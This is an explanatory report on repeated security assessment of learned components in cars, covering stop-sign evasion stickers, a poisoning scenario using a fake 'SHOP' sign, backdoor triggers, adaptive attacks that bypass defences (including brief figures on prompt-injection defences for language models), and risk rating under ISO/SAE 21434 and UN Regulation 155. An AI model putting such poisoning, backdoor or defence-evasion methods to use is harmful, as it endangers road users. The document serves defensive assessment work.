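# Repeated security assessment of machine-learning components in vehicles: checking models and data from development to the end of service

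## Learned components in vehicles and what can go wrong with them

A learned component is a part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Cars use learned components to recognise traffic signs, lane markings and people, and increasingly to plan how to drive. Sign recognition is now close to standard equipment. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least thirteen of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States offer it, based on the brands' websites and manuals.

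An attacker can deliberately make a vehicle's machine-learning component fail, for example by putting a carefully designed sticker on a road sign. A security assessment examines and documents how an attacker could attempt this and how the component behaves under such attempts. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, February 2021), a joint study by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommended repeating the assessment throughout the component's life.

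How much a wrong output matters depends partly on who is driving. The standard SAE J3016 sorts vehicles into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At levels 1 and 2, a driver assistance system supports a driver who stays responsible, and a misread sign may only put a wrong symbol on the dashboard. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. At levels 3 and 4, it does so only under stated operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which its developers designed it.

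### From a stop sign to the brakes

Engineers usually divide automated driving into perception, planning and control, with each stage passing its results to the next. Suppose a car with an ADS is approaching a stop sign at a junction at 50 km/h. Dede and colleagues put the range of a car's camera at up to 100 metres, which this car covers in about seven seconds.

The camera turns light into a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour. Ordinary hardware and code do this and may also filter or resize the picture. A neural network, typically a convolutional one, then applies small filters to every part of the image. Some filters respond to edges or dark patches, and deeper layers respond to more complicated patterns. The numbers in the network's filters come from training rather than from an engineer. The network outputs a box around the sign and a score for each category it can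 recognise, perhaps 0.97 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit 30", and the software picks the category with the highest score.

The processing after the detector is more of a mix of learned and hand-written parts. From tests on commercial cars, Wang and colleagues inferred that sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed the sign, however long that takes. This looks like a hand-written rule, but the tests cannot confirm this and the makers do not publish their code. The software may also combine the camera's result with radar or lidar (laser range-finding), or compare the sign with a digital map.

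Planning has several parts. Route planning finds a good path through a network of junctions, which classical graph algorithms do well without learning. Behavioural planning picks the manoeuvre. In a conventional design, it is a finite state machine, a list of driving states with written conditions for moving between them. For example, a detected stop sign puts the car into the state "stop before the junction". Motion planning then works out a path and speed profile that the car can physically follow. Dede and colleagues judged in 2021 that learned motion planners were not mature enough for commercial cars, but Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), in a review by JRC staff and outside experts, describe end-to-end deep learning as becoming predominant in planning. It is hard to know how far this holds for any particular car on sale, because manufacturers release little about what their systems contain.

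The last stage, control, repeatedly compares the planned speed with the measured speed and adjusts the brakes to reduce the difference. This is mostly classical control engineering, and Fernández Llorca et al. give AI a smaller role here than in perception or planning.

In the conventional design, a learned detector feeds a chain of ordinary code, and the car can do the wrong thing even when that code works perfectly. If the detector misreads a stop sign as "speed limit 30", no later step will brake for the stop sign unless a map or another sensor contradicts the detector. End-to-end designs merge the stages into one network that takes in images and produces a path or even steering commands, so an assessor may find no separate "stop sign" output to check.

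### Training data, weights and updates

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. For a sign recogniser the training data are images with the correct label attached to each. Write x for an image, y for its label, θ for the weights and f(x; θ) for the model's output. Training searches for weights that make the average error over n examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

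Here ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows as the output moves away from the right label.

A large network can memorise its training images, so a small error on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore hold back two further sets of images. They use the validation set during development to choose between settings and versions, and the test set at the end to estimate performance on images that influenced none of those choices. All three sets can still lack the same kind of image, such as signs in snow, and then even an excellent test score is no evidence of how well the network handles that kind.

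When the developers are satisfied with the model, they fix its weights and install them, with the code that runs them, on one of the car's electronic control units. The car uses those weights until someone replaces them, for instance through an over-the-air update, in which the manufacturer sends new software or weights by radio. Dede and colleagues describe cars that also send data back to the manufacturer, reporting situations in which the model was very uncertain so that staff can correct its answers and use the cases to train the next version. A car in service can therefore supply training data for its own replacement model, which is useful to the developers and also to an attacker.

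### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks first by when they happen, during training or after deployment.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the weights. In the notation above, the attacker looks for a small change δ to an image that makes ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) large, often with the same gradient calculations that training uses. On the road, δ has to be a physical object. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) shows a sticker on a stop sign that led a recognition system to classify it as an "end of speed limit" sign. The pattern must still work when the angle, light and blur change, so attackers include random versions of those changes in the calculation. They do not always need the weights, because a pattern that fools one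 model often fools a similar one, and they can prepare it on a substitute.

A poisoning attack changes training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. In a hypothetical case from Dede and colleagues, an attacker puts up a sign that is shaped like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Passing cars stop to be safe and report an anomaly. A human operator sees from the picture that it is not a traffic sign and labels it "do not stop". The attacker repeats this with several vehicles until an update incorporates what was learned from these labels. From then on, a sticker that turns the T of a real stop sign into an H may be enough to cause a crash. A check for wrong labels would find nothing, because the operator labelled each picture correctly.

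A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A sign recogniser with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square is stuck to the sign. Backdoors are hard for an assessor to find because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the model passes. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on triggers made with fluorescent ink, notes a practical weakness of more obvious triggers: they affect every passing car until the attacker comes back to remove them.

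An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. NIST also describes model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's weights, and lists suppliers of model technology as a possible route. Dede and colleagues describe a cruder variant, which could work even if the training data were clean. An intruder on a manufacturer's update server sends the whole fleet a rogue model that fails to detect pedestrians.

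### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Benign accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct when nobody interferes, and adversarial accuracy is the share that are correct under attack. In a hypothetical example, a recogniser that labels 980 of 1,000 sign images correctly has a benign accuracy of 98%. If an attacker modifies the same images and the recogniser still labels 410 correctly, its adversarial accuracy against that attack is 41%.

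The figure applies only to the attack tested. A stronger method or a larger permitted sticker would give a lower figure for the same weights. Results also depend on the model. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which researchers commonly attack, with more generic designs and found the two commonly attacked networks significantly more susceptible. Results on those two networks therefore probably overstate the danger to other classifiers.

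Neither figure is the failure rate of a car. For example, to hide a stop sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected, an attack must succeed at every moment when the detector could otherwise detect the sign. If the attack has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign from the car only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments gives about a 65% chance overall (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

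Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on real cars of four commercial models, in 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle. Twenty-eight combinations had no effect, although the original papers had reported an average success rate of about 52%. This is only partly reassuring, because the attack worked every time against certain functions.

### Faults, unexpected situations and attacks

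A car may miss a stop sign because of a repairable fault, such as a dirty or failing camera, a programming error, or a batch of wrongly labelled training images. It may also miss the sign when every part works as its developers built it, because the scene lies outside what the training data covered. Dede and colleagues mention a stop sign partly covered by snow. Someone may also have deliberately caused the car to miss the sign.

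The 2021 study itself uses only two groups, intentional and unintentional threats. Splitting the unintentional threats further is useful because repairing a defect and widening the training data are different tasks. The boundary between them is not sharp. If a system's operating conditions include snow, missing snow scenes could fairly be called a defect of the data set.

The cause of a real crash can be hard to determine. In 2020, a car with driver assistance ran into an overturned truck on a highway in Taiwan. According to the JRC brief, preliminary studies suggested that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene, while the radar's resolution may have been too low to place the truck in the car's lane. Nobody attacked the car, but an attacker would try to produce the same error, in which the system fails to detect an obstacle.

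This overlap arises because the network computes its scores from pixel values. The input does not record why the pixels differ from those of a clean sign, so a scratch, a patch of snow and a sticker can shift the scores in the same way. Researchers at Kyung Hee University and SeoulTech have deliberately exploited this with a method called Adversarial Wear and Tear, which uses the look of naturally worn signs to attack the network, as Automotive Testing Technology International reports. A person who inspected such a sign might well attribute its appearance to age.

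The model's confidence does not distinguish the cases either. Dede and colleagues reproduce a well-known example in which a network classified a slightly altered picture of a school bus as guacamole with a score of 0.98. The cause is just as hard to find in the model's weights. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a case study on traffic signs by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, points out that a network may have billions of parameters with no structure that a human can interpret, so developers cannot give broad guarantees of correct behaviour. To find the cause, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as the stored image, the sign itself or the history of the training data.

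Because accidental failures and attacks share a mechanism, making a model more robust to unusual inputs often helps against both. But their frequencies differ, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and repeat a trick that works. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, and risk ratings have to account for this.

### Who controls the component from data to retirement

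Several organisations handle a learned component during its life, and each has its own opportunities to check or damage it. The division of work below is typical but varies between companies.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually controls it | An opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Test cars, customers' cars and simulators supply scenes; people label them | Data provider, supplier or vehicle maker | Planted scenes, altered images or labels |
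| Training | An algorithm sets the weights, often starting from an existing model | Supplier, or a maker with its own software team | A backdoor in the starting model; altered code |
| Integration | Engineers connect the component to cameras, planner and brakes | Supplier and vehicle maker | A tampered module on the car's internal network |
| Approval | An authority checks the vehicle type against the rules before sale | Vehicle maker applies, authority decides | Few direct ones, but tests can miss a backdoor |
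| Service | The component handles live images; the car may report difficult cases | Vehicle maker, with the owner or operator | Stickers, projected light, false sensor signals |
| Update | New weights or software replace the old | Vehicle maker, often with material from the supplier | Poisoned reports from the road; a hijacked update server |
| Retirement | Updates end, and later the vehicle leaves the road | Maker ends support; owner scraps the vehicle | Known weaknesses that nobody will repair |

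Dede and colleagues note that most manufacturers buy their electronic control units from other firms, so one vehicle can contain dozens of units from several companies. They cite Tesla as a newcomer that integrates its own. Suppliers may in turn rely on other firms. The engineering company FEV, for example, offers sign-recognition developers synthetic training images and "continuously updated AI models and datasets" (*Traffic Sign Classification*, 2025). Developers also download pre-trained models that anyone can publish online, often with no guarantee of where they came from. BSI warns that poisoning is more likely when data or pre-trained models come from external sources.

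A vehicle maker may test a finished component and sell the car under its own name without ever having seen the images used to train the component. The supplier may know those images well but not know how the component behaves in traffic three years later.

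## Why one assessment is not enough

A security assessment tests one version of a model, using a particular set of images and the attacks its testers know. Dede and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings go out of date because AI models can change their behaviour over time. They wanted developers to assess security and robustness throughout a model's life, and in particular to check that updates do not add exploitable weaknesses. They thought this had become more pressing because pre-trained models from third parties were spreading and models were "constantly learning" from new data.

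They made six recommendations:

- Monitor and maintain the models. Proactive monitoring looks for improvements to put into software updates, while reactive monitoring detects a wrong output and traces its cause. Engineers can also run the same situation before and after an update.
- Carry out risk assessments that specifically consider the AI components, throughout their life.
- Prepare alternative plans and a response for incidents.
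- Test vehicles in operation continuously and feed the lessons back.
- Keep audit trails and logs, so that investigators can later work out how the system reached a decision.
- Add validation checkpoints that limit the effect of erroneous data.

These are headings more than procedures. They give no interval, no pass mark and no size of change that should prompt a new assessment.

### Do cars learn while they drive?

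In the 2021 study's scenarios, models change through a cycle of fleet reports, retraining and updates. This is slower than a model adjusting itself while the car is driving, which is what "constantly learning" suggests. JRC also says that cars receive what is learned from new data through updates. Dede and colleagues recommend "limited plasticity after deployment", meaning that a model should have little ability to change once it is in the car.

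Researchers have developed models that learn during the drive. For example, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a method that lets a planner adapt to unfamiliar surroundings while in use. Manufacturers disclose too little to rule out something similar in a car on sale, but both EU documents describe a series of releases.

The weights stay the same between releases, so the model gives the same output for the same image on day 1 and day 300, and a finding about those weights remains valid. When a new release is installed, the old finding describes software that is no longer in the car. The 2021 claim therefore holds for the series of releases and supports checking each one. If manufacturers were to let models adapt on the road, each car could end up with slightly different weights, and an assessor would have to test the rule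 by which the model adapts.

Releases can be frequent. In a talk published by the MLOps Community, a speaker from the self-driving truck company Kodiak mentioned both about 500 releases a year and about 30 a day. The figures conflict, but even 500 a year is more than one a day. Kodiak had 36 vehicles at the time, and a maker with millions of privately owned cars probably releases less often.

A car that never receives an update can still outlive its assessment, because the roads and the attackers' knowledge change anyway.

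### A new version can lose old protection

A finding that a model resists a particular attack is valid only until the model changes. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to resist one attack and then to resist others one at a time, as a manufacturer might when researchers publish new attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories.

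The first attack makes small changes to pixel values, and the classifier labelled 69.7% of the attacked images correctly. The second, StAdv, slightly distorts the image's geometry, and accuracy under it was 2.08%. Brief extra training on StAdv raised this to 54.5%, but accuracy under the first attack fell to 45.45%, and accuracy on unattacked images fell from 91.17% to 80.89%. An assessor who tested only StAdv would have recorded a large improvement. After further training against a third attack, accuracy under StAdv dropped to 11.17%.

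Dai and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by adding a penalty to the training objective for large shifts in the model's scores under attack. Accuracy under the first attack then fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. These percentages are a poor guide to how a sign recogniser would perform, since the pictures were tiny and were altered digitally. But a sign recogniser would probably lose accuracy in the same way, because training against a new attack adjusts the same weights that protected against the old one.

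Replacing the whole model can also introduce new errors. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that attacks succeeded against a more robust replacement on roughly 2% to 6% of test images on which they had failed against the old model.

### New training data can make the old test too easy

A data check covers only the data that exists on the day it is done. A January check that finds no planted examples in a supplier's images provides no evidence about the data vehicles send back in June.

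New data can also undermine the finding that the test set is independent of the training set. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIM, a common benchmark of recorded drives for end-to-end planners, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. To measure the effect, the researchers trained each planner twice, once on the original data split and once on a split that keeps training and test areas apart. They then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training.

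Three planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained in the test areas. A planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so differences between the two training sets other than location explain only part of the loss. DiffusionDrive lost the most, and the share of scenes in which it failed completely rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its loss was 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Planners trained on the original data also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see, which suggests that they had memorised the streets.

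Poh and colleagues cite a contrary result from an earlier experiment by Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one planner's score. That test partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the removal and tested on recorded scenes, two planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. It remains open whether the effect would also appear in re-rendered scenes.

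As its fleet sends in more data, a manufacturer's training set may come to include the streets where its test drives were recorded. The test score can then rise even though the car drives no better anywhere else. Running the same test again would only reproduce the inflated score, so the manufacturer would need new test locations.

### The same model in other places, weather and years

Measurements of benign accuracy become outdated when the driving environment changes, for example when a car crosses a border, even if the model's weights stay the same. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* includes an experiment with SparseDrive, a planner trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Adaptation during the drive lowered the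 rate in all three districts, in one of them from 0.45% to 0.25%, but the rate remained above the Boston level in each. JRC raises a related concern that the data used for systems developed in the United States and China may not reflect the EU's multilingual signs and narrow roads.

Weather and darkness can matter as much as place. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on scenes with fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. The largest drop was 62.90%, at night. The detectors performed best on cars and worst on buses.

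That figure probably overstates the effect of darkness alone. The clear images came from one data set and the difficult ones from another, so the drop also includes the effect of any other differences between the two sets. The night set is also small, with 487 images and only 22 trucks.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, avoided the first problem by changing one condition at a time in a simulator, where a model steered the car and its mistakes affected what it saw next. Going from rural to urban roads and going from day to night each reduced performance by about 31%, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. A change of season could also reduce it drastically, especially when combined with a change from day to night. Models that used image features from large pre-trained networks stayed above 85% success after three simultaneous changes, while all the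 others fell below 50%. So there is no general rate at which findings go out of date, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a rate measured for another company's model.

Slower changes are harder to study. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists ageing sensors, changing fashions and new technologies among the causes of distribution shift over a vehicle's life. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) uses 2,192 simulated images to study the effect of light, weather, season and camera changes on sign recognition. Neither paper tracks a real component over years of driving.

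The clearest long series comes from another field and consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which models must classify as male or female. *Drift Happens* (2026) confirms an earlier result that accuracy falls as the gap between the training years and the test years grows. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), which uses the same portraits, accuracy around 1970 was 99% on familiar years and 77% on later ones. The model still reached about 90% of the performance that the method treats as achievable on the later portraits, so most of the drop came from harder pictures rather than from an outdated model. For a vehicle, a falling score would therefore be a reason to withdraw the old figure, but it would not prove that retraining will restore it.

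None of these studies of place, weather and time included an attacker. Even so, adversarial accuracy measured on clear daytime images is unlikely to hold at night, because a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error in a detector that is already close to one.

### Attackers adapt to published defences

An assessment may find a component secure because it has a defence, such as a filter that detects manipulated images. That finding can stop being true even if the car and the road stay the same, because someone may design an attack to get past the defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

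*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises how defences against adversarial examples have repeatedly failed. In early work, Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed detection methods. In 2018, researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences disrupted the gradient calculations behind many evasion attacks but did not remove the model's errors. Attackers circumvented them, for example by substituting an approximate gradient. In 2020, another group found that similar methods could break all thirteen newer defences it evaluated.

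The pattern has continued with *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which reports adaptive attacks that bypass state-of-the-art post-processing defences for image models. These defences are add-ons that aim to stop attackers from learning from the scores a model returns to repeated queries. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two evaluations from 2025. One tested eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input and bypassed them all, with success rates above 50%. The other reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that human attackers are still often more successful than automated attacks on such systems. Language models differ from sign recognisers, so these percentages should not be used in a vehicle's risk rating.

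Dai and colleagues give a way to quantify the effect. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows at time t. An image counts as safe only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in K(t). If the weights and test images stay the same, adding attacks to K(t) can lower the share of safe images but never raise it. The first classifier in their experiment scored 69.7% when K(t) contained only the attack it had trained against, and 1.24% with three more attacks in the set.

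Some defences last longer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images, has held up against attacks tailored to defeat it. But it protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Certified defences mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the output. New attacks cannot overturn a valid guarantee while the model's weights stay the same. However, the guarantee typically covers only changes even smaller than ones people already cannot see, so a sticker on a stop sign is far too large to be covered.

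It is debatable how far this record applies to cars. Most of the successful adaptive attacks were on models to which the attackers had full access, and most of the published sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect. A broken defence therefore does not show that a car is easy to attack, but it does remove one of the assessor's reasons for calling the car secure.

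Attacks may also become cheaper to adapt. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own. One of its measures is the number of defences for which accuracy under attack falls below half of the accuracy without an attack. If models become reliable at this task, someone with a language-model subscription may later be able to carry out an attack that needed a specialist at the time of the assessment.

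### Cost and paperwork

Repeating every test for every release would take a great deal of engineering time. If a full assessment took two engineers one week, 500 releases a year would require 1,000 engineer-weeks, or more than twenty people working full-time. The Kodiak speaker said the whole company had about 200 people. A slow assessment can also do harm by delaying a release that fixes a known weakness.

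There are ways to reduce the work. Dede and colleagues recommend automated security tests that run on each proposed software change, which would leave specialists free for larger changes and new attacks. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5* suggests giving different regions their own models, so that a change needed in one region does not require a safety check for the whole fleet. This could save effort on each update, but the manufacturer would have to maintain and assess several models.

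The worry about paperwork is harder to answer. Because the six recommendations set no pass mark, a manufacturer could repeat last year's attack on the same images, get the same result and file it. Such a rerun has some value, since it would have revealed the fall from 69.7% to 45.45% in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. But it would not reveal a new attack, or a test route that has since entered the training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that when a detector of malicious instructions does 10% better on a fixed benchmark, it is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

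A useful repeat assessment keeps some old tests for comparison and adds new ones each time. Its results must also be able to delay a release or restrict where a function operates. Otherwise, the objection that repeated assessment is just paperwork is correct.

### Fixed dates or a response to changes

Dede and colleagues do not say when to repeat an assessment. A manufacturer could do it at fixed intervals, for instance every January. This picks up slow changes that are not tied to a specific event, such as ageing cameras or the gradual appearance of new kinds of vehicle. However, it misses whatever happens between the dates. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the year, a yearly assessment will find it after six months on average, assuming the tests can detect it. A developer with 500 releases a year would assess only one of them. Fixed dates also waste effort on components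 that have not changed in any relevant way and whose conditions of use have not changed either.

The alternative is to reassess after specific events, such as new weights, a different camera, a launch in another country or the publication of a relevant attack. This works well for planned changes, because the manufacturer can hold back the release until the tests are complete. Other changes lead to reassessment only if somebody notices them. A supplier may alter its training data without telling the manufacturer, and an attacker may keep a new method secret. The manufacturer also has to decide how large a change must be to require reassessment, and twenty updates that each fall below the threshold may together produce a very different model. Gradual distribution shift may never trigger a reassessment unless alarms from vehicles in use reveal it.

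The two approaches mostly miss different problems, so it makes sense to combine them by reassessing after defined changes and giving every finding a maximum age. That age can vary between findings. A mathematical guarantee about a model holds as long as the model's weights are unchanged, but a defence claimed to stop evasion attacks should be tested with new attacks fairly often. Neither approach will reveal a secret attack that the assessors don't think of themselves.

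The maximum age matters most for old cars. Once a manufacturer stops sending updates, no new releases trigger an assessment, but researchers keep publishing attacks that may work on the model still in the car.

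## Choosing what to assess: threats and risk ratings

A manufacturer cannot test every conceivable attack at every release, so it usually chooses which ones to test through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list the attacks on a vehicle function and rate how harmful and how feasible each one is. The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The standard was written with conventional software and electronics in mind, and some of it suits machine-learning components poorly.

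### A threat analysis for a sign recogniser

Take again the car with an ADS that is approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h. A TARA for its learned sign recogniser would go roughly like this:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker could change, block or steal. They include the camera images, the weights, the output that the planner receives, and the training images with their labels. The training images never enter the car, so a team that lists only on-board parts will overlook poisoning.
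2. Describe the damage scenarios. If the output is wrong, the car may drive through the junction and hit a cyclist. It may also brake hard for a stop sign that is not there, so that the car behind runs into it.
3. Describe the threat scenarios that could lead to each kind of damage. One is a sticker that makes the recogniser read "stop" as "speed limit 30". Others are a backdoor in a supplier's model and a false update.
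4. Rate the impact of each damage scenario on safety, money, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. A collision with a cyclist is severe.
5. Work out the attack paths. For the sticker, an attacker has to obtain the recogniser or build a similar one, compute a pattern that survives changes of angle and light, print it and put it on the sign unnoticed.
6. Rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low.
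7. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. Decide on a treatment. The manufacturer can avoid the risk (keep the function away from junctions where only the camera can reveal the duty to stop), reduce it (compare signs with a map), share it (through insurance or a contract with the supplier) or retain it and record why.

The threats with high risk values then get most of the testing.

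A TARA can rate only the threats that somebody identified in step 3. The 2021 study by Dede and colleagues offers five scenarios as a starting point: altered signs or lane markings, interference with data reaching the planner, poisoning of stop-sign detection, rogue software sent from a manufacturer's hacked server, and jamming of sensors or communications combined with false satellite-navigation signals. Only the first and third depend on how a model learns, while the other three could also harm a car that has no learned components.

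### How UN Regulation 155 makes this a condition of approval

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but *UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2025) requires manufacturers to have a risk assessment before a vehicle type can be approved. The regulation, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly produced vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers may choose their own method, and many use the standard. Audi (2025), for example, reports that it took ISO/SAE 21434 into account when designing its compliance system.

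The manufacturer needs an approval authority to approve each vehicle type and to certify its cybersecurity management system, the company-wide processes and responsibilities for handling the risk of attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends. The manufacturer must use them to keep the risk assessment current, monitor vehicles continually after registration, and check whether existing protection still works against newly discovered threats. The certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the approvals of the vehicle types that depend on it come under review and may be withdrawn too.

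Each vehicle type also needs type approval. The authority or its technical service checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed the risks exhaustively, has left identified risks without proportionate protection, or has not tested that protection sufficiently. Manufacturers and suppliers cannot withhold information the authority needs by calling it a trade secret, but the authority must treat it as confidential. This could matter for model weights and training data, which suppliers seldom disclose.

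After approval, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its protective measures are still effective. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

When the authority examines a sample, it has to focus on risks that the assessment rated as high. An attack that the manufacturer rated as low risk may therefore never be tested by anyone else.

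It is less clear how far these duties apply to a learned component. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues from BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT maintained that the regulation does not consider AI-related aspects. But it does require manufacturers to consider "other relevant threats" besides those in its annex, which could well include a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer might argue that a sticker is not covered because it touches no component of the car. An authority could answer that the same definition covers protection of the vehicle's functions. In separate guidance from June 2024, UNECE (2024) recommended that AI systems in vehicles be validated and assessed before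 deployment, but this general principle does not specify which attacks to test.

The duty after production is contentious for a different reason, namely its length. It ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation, which may be decades after the last one left the factory. The German carmakers' association VDA, in an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), calls this unworkable. It wants a fixed date for the end of active cybersecurity support, followed by a passive duty to keep observing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, Germany asked the UN working party on automated vehicles in May 2026 which legal basis such duties have after production ends, and what happens if a manufacturer goes out of business. If the duty were shorter, nobody would be obliged to rate new attacks on cars that no longer get new machine-learning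 models.

Other proposals from the same spring concern which authority issues certificates, equipment with negligible risk, the separate approval of components, and attacks through the operators of automated vehicles. None would add a test specifically for learned components.

### The same car rated on two dates

One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates the feasibility of an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment it requires. A higher total means the attack is more demanding and therefore less feasible. The scores below come from the ratings in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026).

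Suppose an analyst rates the sticker attack shortly before approval, when an expert would need several months and confidential details of the recogniser to find a pattern that works from a moving car. Two years later, somebody publishes a program that generates such patterns without those details. A person with some technical skill can now learn to use it and print a sticker within a week.

| Factor | Before the tool | Points | After the tool | Points |
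|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months | More than 4 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the component | Confidential | 7 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | More than 21 | | 8 |
| Feasibility | | Low or very low | | High |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | | 3 at most | | 5 |

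Up to a month's work scores 4 points, which would bring the first total to 21, a low feasibility. Several months score more, so the first rating cannot be higher than low. The second total, 8 points, counts as high feasibility and raises the risk value to the maximum, although the car's model weights and camera have not changed since its approval. A manufacturer that rated the attack only once would still have it on file as a modest risk.

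Analysts could dispute some of these scores. Anyone can walk up to a road sign at night, so an analyst might give fewer points for opportunity, though this would lower both totals equally. The seven points for confidential knowledge matter more. An analyst who remembered that attackers can prepare a sticker on a substitute model might not have awarded them.

The rating also depends on what the car does with the recogniser's output. If the recogniser only shows a symbol on the dashboard and the driver stays responsible, the impact may be negligible, and the risk value is then 1 even when the attack is easy. The same model can therefore need frequent testing in one car and very little in another. If an update later allows the recogniser to set the car's speed, the manufacturer has to rate the impact again, even if the model's weights have not changed.

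### Where the ratings fit learned components badly

A conventional security flaw, such as a missing check on who sent a command, is at a specific place in the code, so engineers can repair it, test the repair and close that attack path. Evasion attacks usually involve no comparable flaw that engineers could repair. Fernández Llorca et al. describe adversarial examples as inherent to how AI works and "not a bug". Retraining may make a known sticker less effective, but other patterns will still work. "Reduce the risk" in step 8 therefore means lowering an error rate, and the manufacturer has to decide what remaining rate to accept. According to the same review, many AI practitioners regard evasion more as a performance issue than as a security problem. As a result, responsibility for it can fall to a team that does no threat analysis.

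The points also measure the effort of mounting an attack, with no separate term for how often it succeeds. Two stickers that take equal effort to make get the same points, even if one fools the recogniser in 90% of approaches and the other in 2%. The second sticker is nearly useless to an attacker who wants to harm the occupants of one particular car, but it may be good enough for an attacker who does not care which car crashes. If 100 cars pass and each has an independent 2% chance of missing the sign, the chance that at least one misses it is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The cases are not actually independent, since cars with the same model will tend to fail in the same light. Still, an analyst should write down the success rate and the number of cars exposed next to the points.

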